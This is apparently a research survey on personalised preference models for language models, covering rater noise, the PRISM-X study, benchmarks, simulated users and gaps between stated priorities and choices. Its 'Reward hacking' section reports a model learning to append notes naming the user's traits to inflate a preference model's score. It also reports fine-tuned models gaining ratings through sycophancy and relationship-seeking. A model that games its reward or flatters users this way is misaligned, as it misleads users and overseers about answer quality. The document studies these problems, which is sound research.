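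These figures could describe the same data, because the overall rate counts every pair equally while the median counts every person equally. Suppose nine people have two pairs each and are inconsistent on one of them, while a tenth has 82 pairs and is inconsistent on 11. The overall rate is then 20 per cent, but the median person's rate is 50 per cent.

However, the two figures probably come from different sets of pairs. In a robustness check in the same paper, 54.9 per cent of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold are inconsistent, which is close to the median. The smaller set has fewer than one pair for every two PRISM participants, too few to calculate an individual rate for most of them.

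Neither figure measures test-retest agreement, because the similarity threshold applies only to the prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, a person may have scored one answer higher because they liked it more. Most pairs in the larger set probably also compare different answers to the same prompt. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, so the opening prompts of PRISM's 8,011 conversations could produce about 48,000 of them.

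The evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and in 16.7 per cent of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request about overriding a reactor's safety systems. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so it is unclear how much of this is ordinary inconsistency. But the average ratings of the two reactor prompts also differed by 15 points, which random error is less likely to explain.

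### Whether a richer noise model is enough

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that existing methods can already handle all this. A preference model can include a term for each person's consistency and another for how contentious each item is. It can also allow for careless answers by assuming that a small share, λ, are coin flips:

P(A over B) = (1 − λ)·σ(gap) + λ/2

When λ is 0.1, a choice that goes against a gap of 4 has a log loss of 2.7 instead of 4.0, so a single misclick affects the fit less.

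They accept that such extensions are possible but argue that a single noise scale would hide the difference between responses with no preference behind them, which contain no information about the person's values, and responses that depend on wording, which contain some as long as the wording stays fixed. They add that inconsistency isn't symmetric. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters judged prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

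The second argument measures inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of their ratings. This weakens the argument, because prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them may count as inconsistent. The argument also does not show whether removing inconsistent raters leads to better preference models.

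The first argument is better, but it is mainly about data. If the reader judges each pair only once, no model can distinguish near-indifference from a firm preference that depends on the wording. If she judges the same pairs again, both as first worded and reworded, a noise model could estimate the two separately. The distinction affects what a builder should do, because an indifferent person will be happy with either answer, while someone whose choice depends on the wording needs a clearer question.

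### People who use the scale differently

When people give scores instead of choices, a difference in how they use the scale can look like a difference in preference. One person may give 90 to any acceptable answer and another 60. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models each rater's scores as

score = α·r + β + noise

where r is a pooled model's score, α is how many points the rater adds for each unit of it, and β is the rater's baseline. The method first estimates α and β from each rater's own scores, then shrinks them towards the population's values. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

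ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much the true value varies between raters and V is the sampling variance of the rater's own estimate. If a rater's own slope is 18, the population's is 10, τ² is 4 and V is 12, then ω is 0.25 and the fitted slope is 12.

For 1,394 PRISM participants, the typical error in predicting scores fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.6 per cent. Most of the improvement came from learning each person's baseline, which Raj found would help even if the pooled model's scores carried no information. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3 per cent, because the correction only multiplies a person's scores by a positive number and adds a constant, which never changes their order. The correction matters when a builder compares scores between people or relies on the size of the gap between scores, but it can't make a model better at predicting which answer someone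 will pick.

We can use the same weight, ω, to estimate a person's consistency from a few repeats. Suppose agreement averages 68 per cent across people, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If someone gives the same answer on three of five repeats, their own rate is 60 per cent, but that rate gets a weight of only 0.13. The best estimate of their agreement is therefore 67 per cent, almost the same as the 68 per cent we would have estimated without any repeats.

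### Dropping, down-weighting or asking again

A builder should drop an answer when there is good evidence that it carries no information about the person, such as a failed attention check or a high score for a reply that only repeats the question. A contradiction between answers isn't enough reason to drop them. Suppose the reader sees the second of her three comparisons again and this time picks the shorter, more direct reply. If both of her answers to this pair stay in the data, her weights become 0.40 for length and 0.40 for directness, and the predicted gap on her usual pair is zero. Deleting both answers gives the same weights, but the variance of the gap is 1.61 instead of 0.89, because deleting them discards evidence that she is close to indifferent.

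Down-weighting, which multiplies an answer's log loss by a weight between 0 and 1, suits answers that are probably less reliable but not worthless, such as those from a rushed session. However, the Bradley-Terry model already predicts that people with mild preferences will contradict themselves. Down-weighting everyone with low self-agreement would count that inconsistency twice, so the weights should reflect only inconsistency beyond what the gaps between the fitted scores predict.

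Asking again is most useful when the answer would change what the system shows. If e is 0.20 and either preference was equally likely beforehand, one answer identifies the stable preference 80 per cent of the time. Two matching answers raise this to 94 per cent, while two conflicting answers return it to 50 per cent. A third answer breaks the tie, but it is right only 80 per cent of the time, and a question about a new pair might give the system more information.

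If a question is vague or misleading, the system should change it before asking again, perhaps by rewording it or by asking separately which answer is more accurate and which is easier to use. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one. If the person is still split after a clearer question, the system can treat the pair as a tie.

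## Testing whether the personal model beats the pooled one

A personal model is worth using only if it serves people better than a pooled model built with the same care. A test can easily give the personal model an unfair advantage, either by giving it a better base model or longer answers, or by using simulated users who never contradict themselves.

### What a fair test needs

The test should include only people whose comparisons weren't used to train the shared features or choose the settings. For each person, the builder fits the personal model to a few comparisons and tests it on new prompts. The comparisons used for fitting and testing should come from different conversations, because pairs from the same conversation share a topic and often an answer.

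Both models should start from the same language model, train on the same comparisons, and be tuned with equal effort. The pooled model should also take the prompt as input. People's questions partly reveal who they are, so a pooled model can learn that people who ask about medicine tend to want long answers, a preference that might otherwise look like personal taste.

A useful control is to predict each person's choices with weights fitted to somebody else. If accuracy stays the same, the gain came from better shared features and not from anything the model learned about the person.

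The builder then has to test the outputs as well as the predictions. People should compare answers from the two systems without knowing which is which, with the positions randomised. Longer answers tend to win such comparisons, so the analysis needs a correction for length. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, use one that models the chance that system m beats system b as

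P(m beats b) = σ(θ + φ·tanh(Δ/s))

where θ is m's advantage apart from length, Δ is how much longer its answer is, s is the standard deviation of such differences and φ is the fitted effect of length. Setting the length term to zero gives the corrected win rate. If θ is 0.1, φ is 0.4 and the personal model's answers are one standard deviation longer, the raw win rate is 60 per cent and the corrected one is 52.5.

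Correcting for length can also remove a real benefit. If the invented reader likes long answers, a good personal model should write them for her. The builder should therefore report results with and without the correction, and also test a third system, the pooled model with a length setting for each person. If that does as well as the personal model, the builder needs to fit only one number per person.

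### PRISM-X

The best evidence from real people comes from PRISM-X. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries to compare four systems. The base model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The pooled fine-tune was the same model trained by DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the personalised fine-tune added a learned code for each person. The fourth system was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters, prompted with either the person's demographic details or those details and a GPT-4o summary of their PRISM data.

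Each participant completed four rounds, on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had covered the first three. In each round, participants wrote one prompt, saw an answer from each system and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four systems for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and saying how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

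| Measure | Personalised fine-tune | Pooled fine-tune | Base model | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to base | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rating relative to base, in points out of 100 | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Hypothetical weekly payment relative to base | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |
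| Average length of first answer, in characters | about 355 | about 355 | 306 | 262 |

Most of the improvement over the base model came from training on PRISM rather than from personalising. Personalising added 1.46 points to the average rating, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.8. When participants' first choice was one of the two fine-tuned models, it was the personalised one 52.7 per cent of the time. That lead was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). The final rankings showed no detectable difference between the two (p = 0.31).

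Detecting a lead this small, a win rate of 52.7 per cent, with 80 per cent probability takes about 2,700 independent comparisons between the two systems. PRISM-X had about 2,000 rounds without technical errors, and participants chose one of the two fine-tuned models first in only about 1,200 of them.

The gain in ratings also depends on how the analysis treats those errors. In 6.7 per cent of conversations, a system failed to produce an answer at some point, and the pooled model failed most often. The 1.46-point gain comes from a regression that adjusts for these failures. In Kirk and colleagues' alternative analyses, the gain is about 0.9 points without the affected conversations, 0.7 without the affected rounds and 0.4 without the affected participants. The lead in first choices is less sensitive to how failures are treated.

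The personalised model in PRISM-X had trained on each participant's own ratings, so the study doesn't test how well a model adapts to a new person. PRISM has about 46 ratings per person on average, and someone who has made only ten comparisons would probably gain less from personalisation.

The delay might have made the personal codes out of date. To check this, Kirk and colleagues showed participants their 2023 descriptions of an ideal AI, and 92 per cent agreed that these still represented their preferences. When invited to revise them, 47 per cent made changes, mostly small ones. This is good evidence that people's stated priorities were stable, but weaker evidence that their choices were, because someone can still want an AI to be "accurate and polite" but now prefer much shorter answers.

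Prompting did worse than using no personal information at all. Much of this was due to its shorter answers, since its disadvantage in first choices and rankings was no longer significant after adjusting for length. Kirk and colleagues note that they used small models and didn't optimise the prompts, so frontier models may do better. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the acceptability of learning from their ratings or instructions at 74 on average, and that of inferring preferences from demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physical reactions at 53.

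### How much was length and flattery?

Each additional 100 characters in a system's first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. The fine-tuned models wrote about 49 characters more than the base model, enough to multiply the odds by about 1.25. The personalised model's odds were 1.46 times the base model's, and the pooled model's were 1.31 times. Length could therefore account for most of the pooled model's lead and more than half of the personalised model's.

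When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant lead over the base model on all three measures they tested, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. They conclude that the personal codes capture something beyond a taste for long answers. But the smaller drop in the personalised model's lead over the base model doesn't establish that the two fine-tuned models differ, which would require comparing them directly at equal length.

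They also had GPT-5.4 grade the conversations on a scale of 1 to 10 for several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two systems for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking and 0.46 higher for specificity. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

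When these are multiplied together, greater sycophancy and relationship-seeking are associated with about 1.8 of the 6.9 points by which the fine-tuned models led the other two. This correlation doesn't establish that flattery caused the higher ratings. But 1.8 points is more than the total gain from personalisation, and people might not endorse that part of the improvement on reflection. A test that relies on immediate ratings should therefore also measure these traits and check whether the personal model gains by increasing them.

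### Finding people who are worse off

An average gain of 1.46 points could mean that everyone gains a little, or that 60 per cent of people gain 10 points and the rest lose about 11. Counting the people who rated the personal model lower doesn't distinguish these cases. In PRISM-X, one person's ratings had a standard deviation of about 22 points after accounting for the system and topic. With four rounds each, the measured difference between two systems for one person has a standard error of about 15 points. Even if everyone truly gained 1.46 points, about 46 per cent of people would appear worse off.

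The builder can instead estimate how much the true gains vary. If the measured differences across people have a standard deviation of 15, noise explains all of the variation and personalisation harms nobody. If the standard deviation is 18, subtracting the variance due to noise leaves a standard deviation of about 10 for the true gains. With an average gain of 1.46 and a bell-shaped distribution, about 44 per cent of people would then really be worse off. The raw counts would look much the same in both cases.

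Models fitted separately to each person are especially likely to fail for some people. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, had a language model write up to 30 versions of a text, such as a headline or a product review, and used a reward model to pick the best one for a particular user. They measured success by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a text shares with what the user wrote. For product reviews, training a separate reward model for each user led to worse picks than training one model on all users.

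On average, the individual models' scores correlated slightly better with ROUGE than the global model's did (0.43 compared with 0.40). But for a quarter of users, the correlation was below 0.1, because the individual model gave nearly every candidate the same score. The global model had no such users. Zhang and He approximate the expected quality of the selected text as

quality ≈ μ + ρσ·c·√(ln N)

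where μ is the candidates' average quality, σ is its standard deviation, ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality, N is the number of candidates and c is a constant. A perfect selector has a ρ of 1. If ρ is zero, more candidates don't help, and if it is negative, they make the result worse. For titles of scholarly papers, the global model's scores had a negative correlation with ROUGE on 46 per cent of requests, and its selections were no better than random ones.

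They attribute the poor results on product reviews to the users whose models collapsed. This can't fully explain them, since the average of 0.43 already includes those users. Under the formula, the individual models should still have won unless the candidates also varied more in quality for some users than for others.

One solution is to have each individual model predict a variance as well as a score, so that examples it can't predict affect the fit less. An example with a variance of 4 gets a quarter of the weight of one with a variance of 1. With this change, selection improved steadily with more candidates on all five tasks, and closed 51 to 84 per cent of the gap to a perfect selector at 30 candidates. However, the tests used only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories on each task. They also measured how closely the selected text resembled the user's own writing, but users may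 choose to read something different from what they write.

### Personalized RewardBench

A benchmark costs less than an experiment with hundreds of people, but its score can be hard to interpret. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed the points and another that avoided them. A preference model passes if it scores the first answer higher. The highest pass rate in any subject area was 75.94 per cent, achieved by Gemini 3 Flash itself.

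In the main test, the models saw the question and the answers but nothing about the user, so the results don't show the limit of what personal models can do. The models could still beat chance because users partly want what most people want. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general. People rated their helpfulness at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the chosen ones. When Gemini received the user's list of points, it picked the right answer 98 to 99 per cent of the time. This gain of more than 20 percentage points over the main test shows how much information about the user could help on these pairs.

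Adding a user's past questions to the prompt made general preference models less accurate. Ma and colleagues instead trained a separate model to predict the list of points from the user's history, and accuracy was often higher than with no history.

They also tested GPO, VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe against a plain Bradley-Terry model. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, Bradley-Terry was the most accurate in all three subject areas. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, it was less accurate than GPO and VPL in two of them. A builder should therefore repeat a comparison on more than one base model. These results are weak evidence about learning from a few comparisons, though, because the benchmark has only one question per user and the personal methods had to be adapted to work without earlier choices.

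Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark predicts which preference models will lead to better outputs. They used six models to select the best of 16 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.26 between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the selected answers. When they used the models for reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.37. With only six models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy led to the second-best outputs under both methods, so a good score on fixed pairs can't replace a test of the answers people will see.

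### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a language model raises its score without giving people better answers. When a personal preference model does the scoring, the language model can do this simply by mentioning the user. Zhu and colleagues trained language models to answer questions for invented users, each described by a persona. The preference model had learned from pairs of answers rated by GPT-4o. During reinforcement learning, the language model began following its answer with a short note that mentioned the persona's traits. The note raised the score considerably but hardly improved the answer.

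For the invented reader, such a system might mention her love of thorough explanations without making the answer any more thorough. The preference model probably rewards this because answers adapted to a person often mention the person, so the mention predicts the better answer in the training data. Once the language model learns to add the mention without adapting the answer, the mention no longer predicts a better answer.

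Zhu and colleagues replaced the preference model with one that writes a critique of an answer before scoring its helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. The language model then uses the critique to revise its answer, and is trained on both versions. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 53 to 64 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 62 to 77 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one. But the users were still invented, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. GPT-4.1 agreed well with three human experts (average Cohen's kappa of 0.71), but those experts were not the users the answers were meant for.

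Language models used as judges can also overrate personalised answers. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, gave five language models facts about real users that human raters had judged relevant to a prompt. Each model wrote one answer that used the facts and one that didn't. Human raters judged the personalised answer equal to or worse than the generic one in 54.6 per cent of cases. All the language-model judges rated the personalised answers more favourably than people did.

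Several of the judges, all open-weight, rated answers higher when they explicitly mentioned the user's attributes, but such mentions barely affected the human ratings. The models that mentioned attributes most often in their own answers also tended to raise their ratings most for such mentions when judging. The human raters in this study weren't the users either, so they may have missed benefits that only the user would notice.

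A builder can check for this shortcut by deleting the sentences that mention the user and rescoring the answers. If the scores fall sharply although the useful content is unchanged, the preference model is rewarding the mentions. A penalty for drifting from the original language model also helps. Ma and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their reinforcement learning, and with one preference model, the quality score on arts questions fell from 0.12 before training to 0.007 after.

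### Simulated users as judges

Kirk and colleagues repeated PRISM-X with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the participant's demographics, values and description of an ideal AI. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four transcripts from the real person's conversations. In a harder version, it held its own conversations and ranked those. Kirk and colleagues estimated the best agreement one could expect by checking how well participants' ratings matched their own rankings in the same round.

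| Measure | Real participants | Simulated, judging real transcripts | Simulated, holding its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the person's top-ranked system | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Rank correlation with the person's ranking (Kendall's tau) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Share of top rankings for the system shown first | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Share of top rankings for the system shown last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

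Simulated users reproduced the average results well. The strengths estimated from their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98 with those estimated from people's, though there were only four systems. But the simulated users who judged real transcripts got the one comparison that matters for personalisation wrong. They put the pooled fine-tune ahead of the personalised one, whereas people put the personalised one ahead.

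The simulated users predicted individual choices poorly. Random guessing would find a person's favourite 25 per cent of the time, and the odds in the human rankings imply that always naming the personalised fine-tune would succeed about 33 per cent of the time. The simulated users who held their own conversations did no better than this second method, which uses no information about the person.

The topics also differed, with real participants raising abortion, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and recent news, and simulated ones preferring standard policy debates such as universal basic income. In conversations with real participants, a sycophantic message from either side tended to make the other more sycophantic in the next turn. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so. A test with simulated users could therefore miss sycophancy that grows over a real conversation.

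GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues point out that newer simulators, trained specifically to imitate people, may do better. Many experiments in earlier sections used another kind of simulated user, whose choices follow a formula or an existing preference model, so those experiments can't show how much real people disagree.

### Why the gains are small

A simple model separates the possible explanations. Suppose people choose between long and short answers, and a share p of them usually prefer the long one, with p above one half. Everyone picks the answer they usually prefer with probability c. The pooled model predicts the long answer for everybody, and the personal model identifies the usual preference of a share h of people. The personal model's advantage in accuracy is then

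gain = (h − p)(2c − 1)

If c is two thirds, as for the invented reader, and 90 per cent of people prefer long answers, even a perfect personal model gains only 3.3 percentage points over the pooled one. If 60 per cent prefer them, it gains 13.3 points. With 11 comparisons per person, a personal model that follows the majority of that person's answers identifies 88 per cent of preferences correctly. It then gains 9.3 points over the pooled model when 60 per cent of people prefer long answers, but loses 0.7 points when 90 per cent do. Shrinking the personal model towards the average avoids most of this loss, because the model then needs stronger evidence to depart from the population's majority preference.

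Short histories lower h, seriously so for someone with ten comparisons, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. PRISM-X participants had given dozens of ratings, and in the Community Alignment experiment described earlier, personal weights made almost no difference for people with a median of 225 comparisons.

Noise lowers c, which shrinks any advantage in predicting choices. With average ratings, random errors widen the confidence interval but don't make the average difference smaller, so noise in the test can't explain why the gain in PRISM-X was only 1.46 points. Noise in the training data may partly explain the small gain, by making the personal codes less accurate.

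Weak methods also lower h. PRISM-X tested only one personal method on one small model, so a better method might have found more. But personal weights detected the two opposing groups that Eldagla and colleagues planted in PRISM's data, so existing methods can find strong disagreement, though they may miss subtler tastes.

The last explanation is that people in these datasets may mostly want the same things. Kirk and colleagues had expected that training on people with conflicting wishes might make the pooled model worse for each of them, but they found no sign of this. They suggest that most people benefit from training on preferences they share, and that the pooled model may already be partly personal if participants returned to the same topics and wrote in the same style as before. Of the four explanations, limited disagreement seems to fit the average results best, although these experiments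 can't show whether people disagreed little or the methods failed to detect their disagreement.

Defenders of personal models can accept this and argue that an average over all requests is the wrong measure. If the gain grows with disagreement, it will be close to zero on most questions and large on the few where people want different things. The formula and the experiments with simulated users both support this argument. In those experiments, personal models beat a pooled model by the widest margin when tastes vary most.

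The evidence from real people is only suggestive. The ratings in PRISM-X imply that the personalised fine-tune trailed the pooled one by 0.3 points on free topics, and led by 1.6 on emotional wellbeing, 1.8 on values and 2.7 on controversial subjects. This is roughly the pattern defenders would predict. But the 3-point difference between controversial and free topics has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, and when measured by first choices, the lead was largest on emotional wellbeing.

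A direct test would have many people judge the same pairs of answers. The builder would use one group's choices to sort the pairs into sets by how much people disagree, then use a different group to measure the personal model's lead over the pooled one on each set. People would have to judge some pairs twice, to separate firm disagreement from indifference. PRISM can't support this test because its participants almost never judged the same pair.

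## How stated priorities and choices come apart

A model fitted to the invented reader's choices gives length a positive weight, but when asked what matters in an answer, she says accuracy. If a builder could learn as much from one question as from ten comparisons, the comparisons would waste the reader's time. The builder therefore needs to know how closely her stated priorities match her choices, and how to interpret any differences.

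PRISM participants rated the importance of various attributes before they saw any answers, so their stated priorities can be compared with how they later rated answers. Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using the ratings that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 answers, all replies to the opening prompt of a conversation.

### What raised an answer's rating

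They measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were stand-ins for attributes in the survey. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words, and for "safe" they counted cautionary phrases. The other five, which included length, lists and refusals, did not match any survey attribute. They then estimated how many rating points were associated with each feature, comparing only answers that the same person had seen to the same prompt, and adjusting for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

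Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation received 5.56 more points out of 100, with the other features held constant. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, lists and headings with 1.93 more, and refusal language with 2.14 fewer. Cautionary phrases had almost no association with ratings. The five features that no survey question mentioned explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven that stood in for survey questions.

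The 5.56-point difference is an association, and longer answers may also have been better in ways that the twelve features don't measure. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a difference of only 1.84 points. The result also applies only to PRISM's short answers.

A preference model can also favour longer answers without having learned this from people's choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained preference models on existing comparisons after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. With half the pairs swapped, the comparisons contain no information about what people prefer, yet the correlation between the models' scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A builder who finds that a personal model rewards length should therefore check whether the person's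 own choices favour longer answers.

### When stated priorities predict ratings

To see whether stated priorities matched ratings, Chen and colleagues expressed each person's importance ratings relative to that person's average. A high score means the attribute mattered more to the person than the other six did. If people reward what they say they value, someone with a high score for safety should give more weight to the text measure of safety.

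On average, people who rated an attribute as more important did not give clearly more weight to its text measure. An importance rating one standard deviation higher went with only 0.09 more rating points of weight, with a standard error of 0.08. Helpfulness was the clearest exception, since people who rated it as more important gave more weight to relevance.

Two other measures of the same attributes gave different results. One combines all twelve features, weighting each by how well it predicts what participants said they perceived in the answers they chose. The other ignores the text and scores an answer by how strong other participants thought the model that wrote it was on the attribute. The table shows, in rating points, how much the weight on each measure rose with the stated priority.

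| Measure of the attribute | Estimated separately | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Text measure | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Combination of twelve features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Profile of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People who said that an attribute mattered to them gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. This match is specific to the attribute, rather than a result of some models being better at everything. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average fell from 0.93 to −0.06, even though the seven profiles are closely correlated.

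The difference is also small, at 0.93 points in a dataset where the ratings within a conversation typically spanned 52 points. Some of the profiles' advantage may come from averaging over many raters, which makes them more reliable than a count of phrases in one answer. Because a profile gives every answer from a model the same value, it can't help a system choose between two answers from that model.

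### Asking about something concrete

After each conversation, PRISM participants could write feedback in their own words. Chen and colleagues searched this feedback for requests about length. They found requests for shorter answers from 7 per cent of participants and for longer or more detailed answers from 24 per cent. The search missed most indirect requests, such as those for more examples, so the true shares are probably higher.

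People's requests for shorter or longer answers did predict their ratings. The measure was the share of a person's other conversations that included a request for shorter answers, minus the share that included a request for longer ones. Each 0.1 increase in this difference was associated with a length weight 0.6 points lower. The relation was weaker but still held when the measure included only requests made before the rated answers. A person's relative priorities over the seven survey attributes did not detectably improve the prediction.

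Someone who asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations, and never for longer ones, would have a length weight about 1.2 points below that of someone who made no requests. Because the average weight is 5.56, they would usually still favor longer answers. The request indicates that they value length less than other people do, and a builder who took it as an instruction to always pick the shorter answer would overcorrect.

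Participants' reasons for particular choices were less informative about the text. They rated how much each attribute had mattered to their choice, and these ratings followed how well they thought the chosen answer did on that attribute (a standardised association of 0.55). The ratings had almost no relation to the text measure of the attribute (0.03) or to length (0.05). The strong association may be partly inflated, because participants gave both ratings at the same time and in similar words. If the reader says she chose an answer because it was informative, a builder learns that it seemed informative to her but not what made it seem so.

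### People differ, but six conversations barely show how

To conclude from people's differences that a personal model will help, we also need to show that the data are enough to estimate how a given person differs and that the estimate improves predictions.

The evidence that people weight features differently is fairly good. Chen and colleagues fitted a model in which each feature's weight varies from person to person and from one conversation to the next. Five of the twelve features showed stable differences between people after correction for multiple tests. The differences were largest for length, whose weight averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people, in units that adjust for how widely each person spreads their ratings. The test statistic for length was 103 in the real data and never exceeded 8 in data simulated without stable differences. A cruder method with fewer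 assumptions was too imprecise to confirm this.

If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of people prefer shorter answers and the rest prefer longer ones to varying degrees. People do differ, then, but a personal model can gain little from the difference. In the earlier example, where 90 per cent of people preferred long answers, a perfect personal model gained only about 3 percentage points.

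Estimating one person's weights is much harder than detecting that weights vary between people. Chen and colleagues randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights from each half. The correlation between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.02. This is consistent with weights varying between people, because estimates from three conversations are very noisy. When Chen and colleagues simulated people who differ as much as the fitted model implies, the correlation for length was still only 0.04.

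A correlation of 0.044 between estimates from three conversations each means that only 4.4 per cent of their variance reflects stable differences between people. With six conversations, the share is about 8 per cent, so shrinkage would move the estimate of a person's length weight only that far from the population's average towards the person's own data. The person's data would count as much as the average after about 65 conversations like those in PRISM. Fewer would be enough with a method that uses the data more efficiently, or with pairs chosen to differ in length.

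To test whether personal information is useful, they predicted the order of answers in held-out conversations. A pooled linear model got 65.8 per cent of pairs right. The table shows how accuracy changed with each addition, in percentage points.

| Change to the pooled linear model | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities, linked to text measures | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
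| Stated priorities, linked to model profiles | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Weights fitted to the person's other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| The person's taste for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Requests and comments in the person's written feedback | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| No personal information, but a more flexible pooled model | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

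The flexible pooled model, which combined many small decision trees and trained directly on pairs, gained more than eight times as much as the best personal addition. The intervals don't correct for the number of comparisons, so even the gain from written feedback might be chance.

The personal weights slightly improved predictions of how high the ratings were, but not of which answer ranked first. These results apply to simple personal models with about five other conversations to learn from. A builder with histories this short should improve the pooled model first, though one with longer histories might get better results from personal models.

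### LiteraryTaste

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller dataset with far more choices per person. Its 60 participants answered questions about their reading habits and tastes, then chose one text from each of 100 pairs. Most of the texts were 150-word passages of fiction or poetry, and language models wrote some of them. Three people judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.14).

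Chung and colleagues trained a separate language model for each reader on 90 of that reader's choices. These models predicted 75.8 per cent of each reader's remaining ten choices on average, and about 70 per cent when trained on only 15 choices. Models that used the questionnaire predicted at most about 63 per cent. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use for predicting choices.

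The 75.8 per cent is probably too high, because it is the best of ten test results, one from after each pass through the training data. If the best pass was chosen separately for each set of ten test pairs, a model that guessed at random, independently after each pass, would score about 74 per cent. Successive passes give similar predictions, so the real inflation must be smaller, but it could still be large.

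In two other comparisons, predictions based on a reader's choices were no more accurate than predictions based on the questionnaire. A logistic regression fitted to a reader's own choices was right about 62 per cent of the time. A model that set each reader's weights from the questionnaire did equally well, but the researchers used test results to decide when to stop training it, so its figure may also be too high. Prompting avoids this problem because it involves no such training. Given only the questionnaire and the reader's demographics, OpenAI's o4-mini predicted 61.4 per cent of choices correctly, exactly as many as when given a profile written from 90 choices. Neither comparison included a baseline with no information about the reader, so the ties may mean that the two sources were equally informative or that neither added much.

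Chung and colleagues offer three reasons why stated tastes might predict choices poorly. The questions may have missed what mattered in the passages, 60 readers may be too few to learn how questionnaire answers relate to choices, or readers' stated tastes may conflict with their choices. Only the third reason would mean that people's descriptions of their taste are wrong.

### Do people know what drives their choices?

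The simplest explanation for a gap is that people lack insight into their own judgements. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position. On this view, the reader picks long answers because they are long and says "accuracy" because it sounds like a good reason.

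Newer evidence is more favorable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films to watch, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. For the average person, the correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision-making specialists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

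Many participants used only one attribute for the homes, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed at 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices reported that participant's weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants seem to have known something that their choices didn't reveal. Morris and colleagues also argue that earlier studies underestimated self-insight by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes, when many people use shortcuts.

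*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports a less encouraging average correlation of 0.39 between the weight parents gave an attribute in their choices and the importance they said it had. This isn't directly comparable with the figures above, because it measures whether parents who rate an attribute higher than other parents do also weight it more, while Morris and colleagues compared attributes within one person. Replacing the weights fitted to the choices with the parents' own estimates of them changed 16 per cent of the predicted choices.

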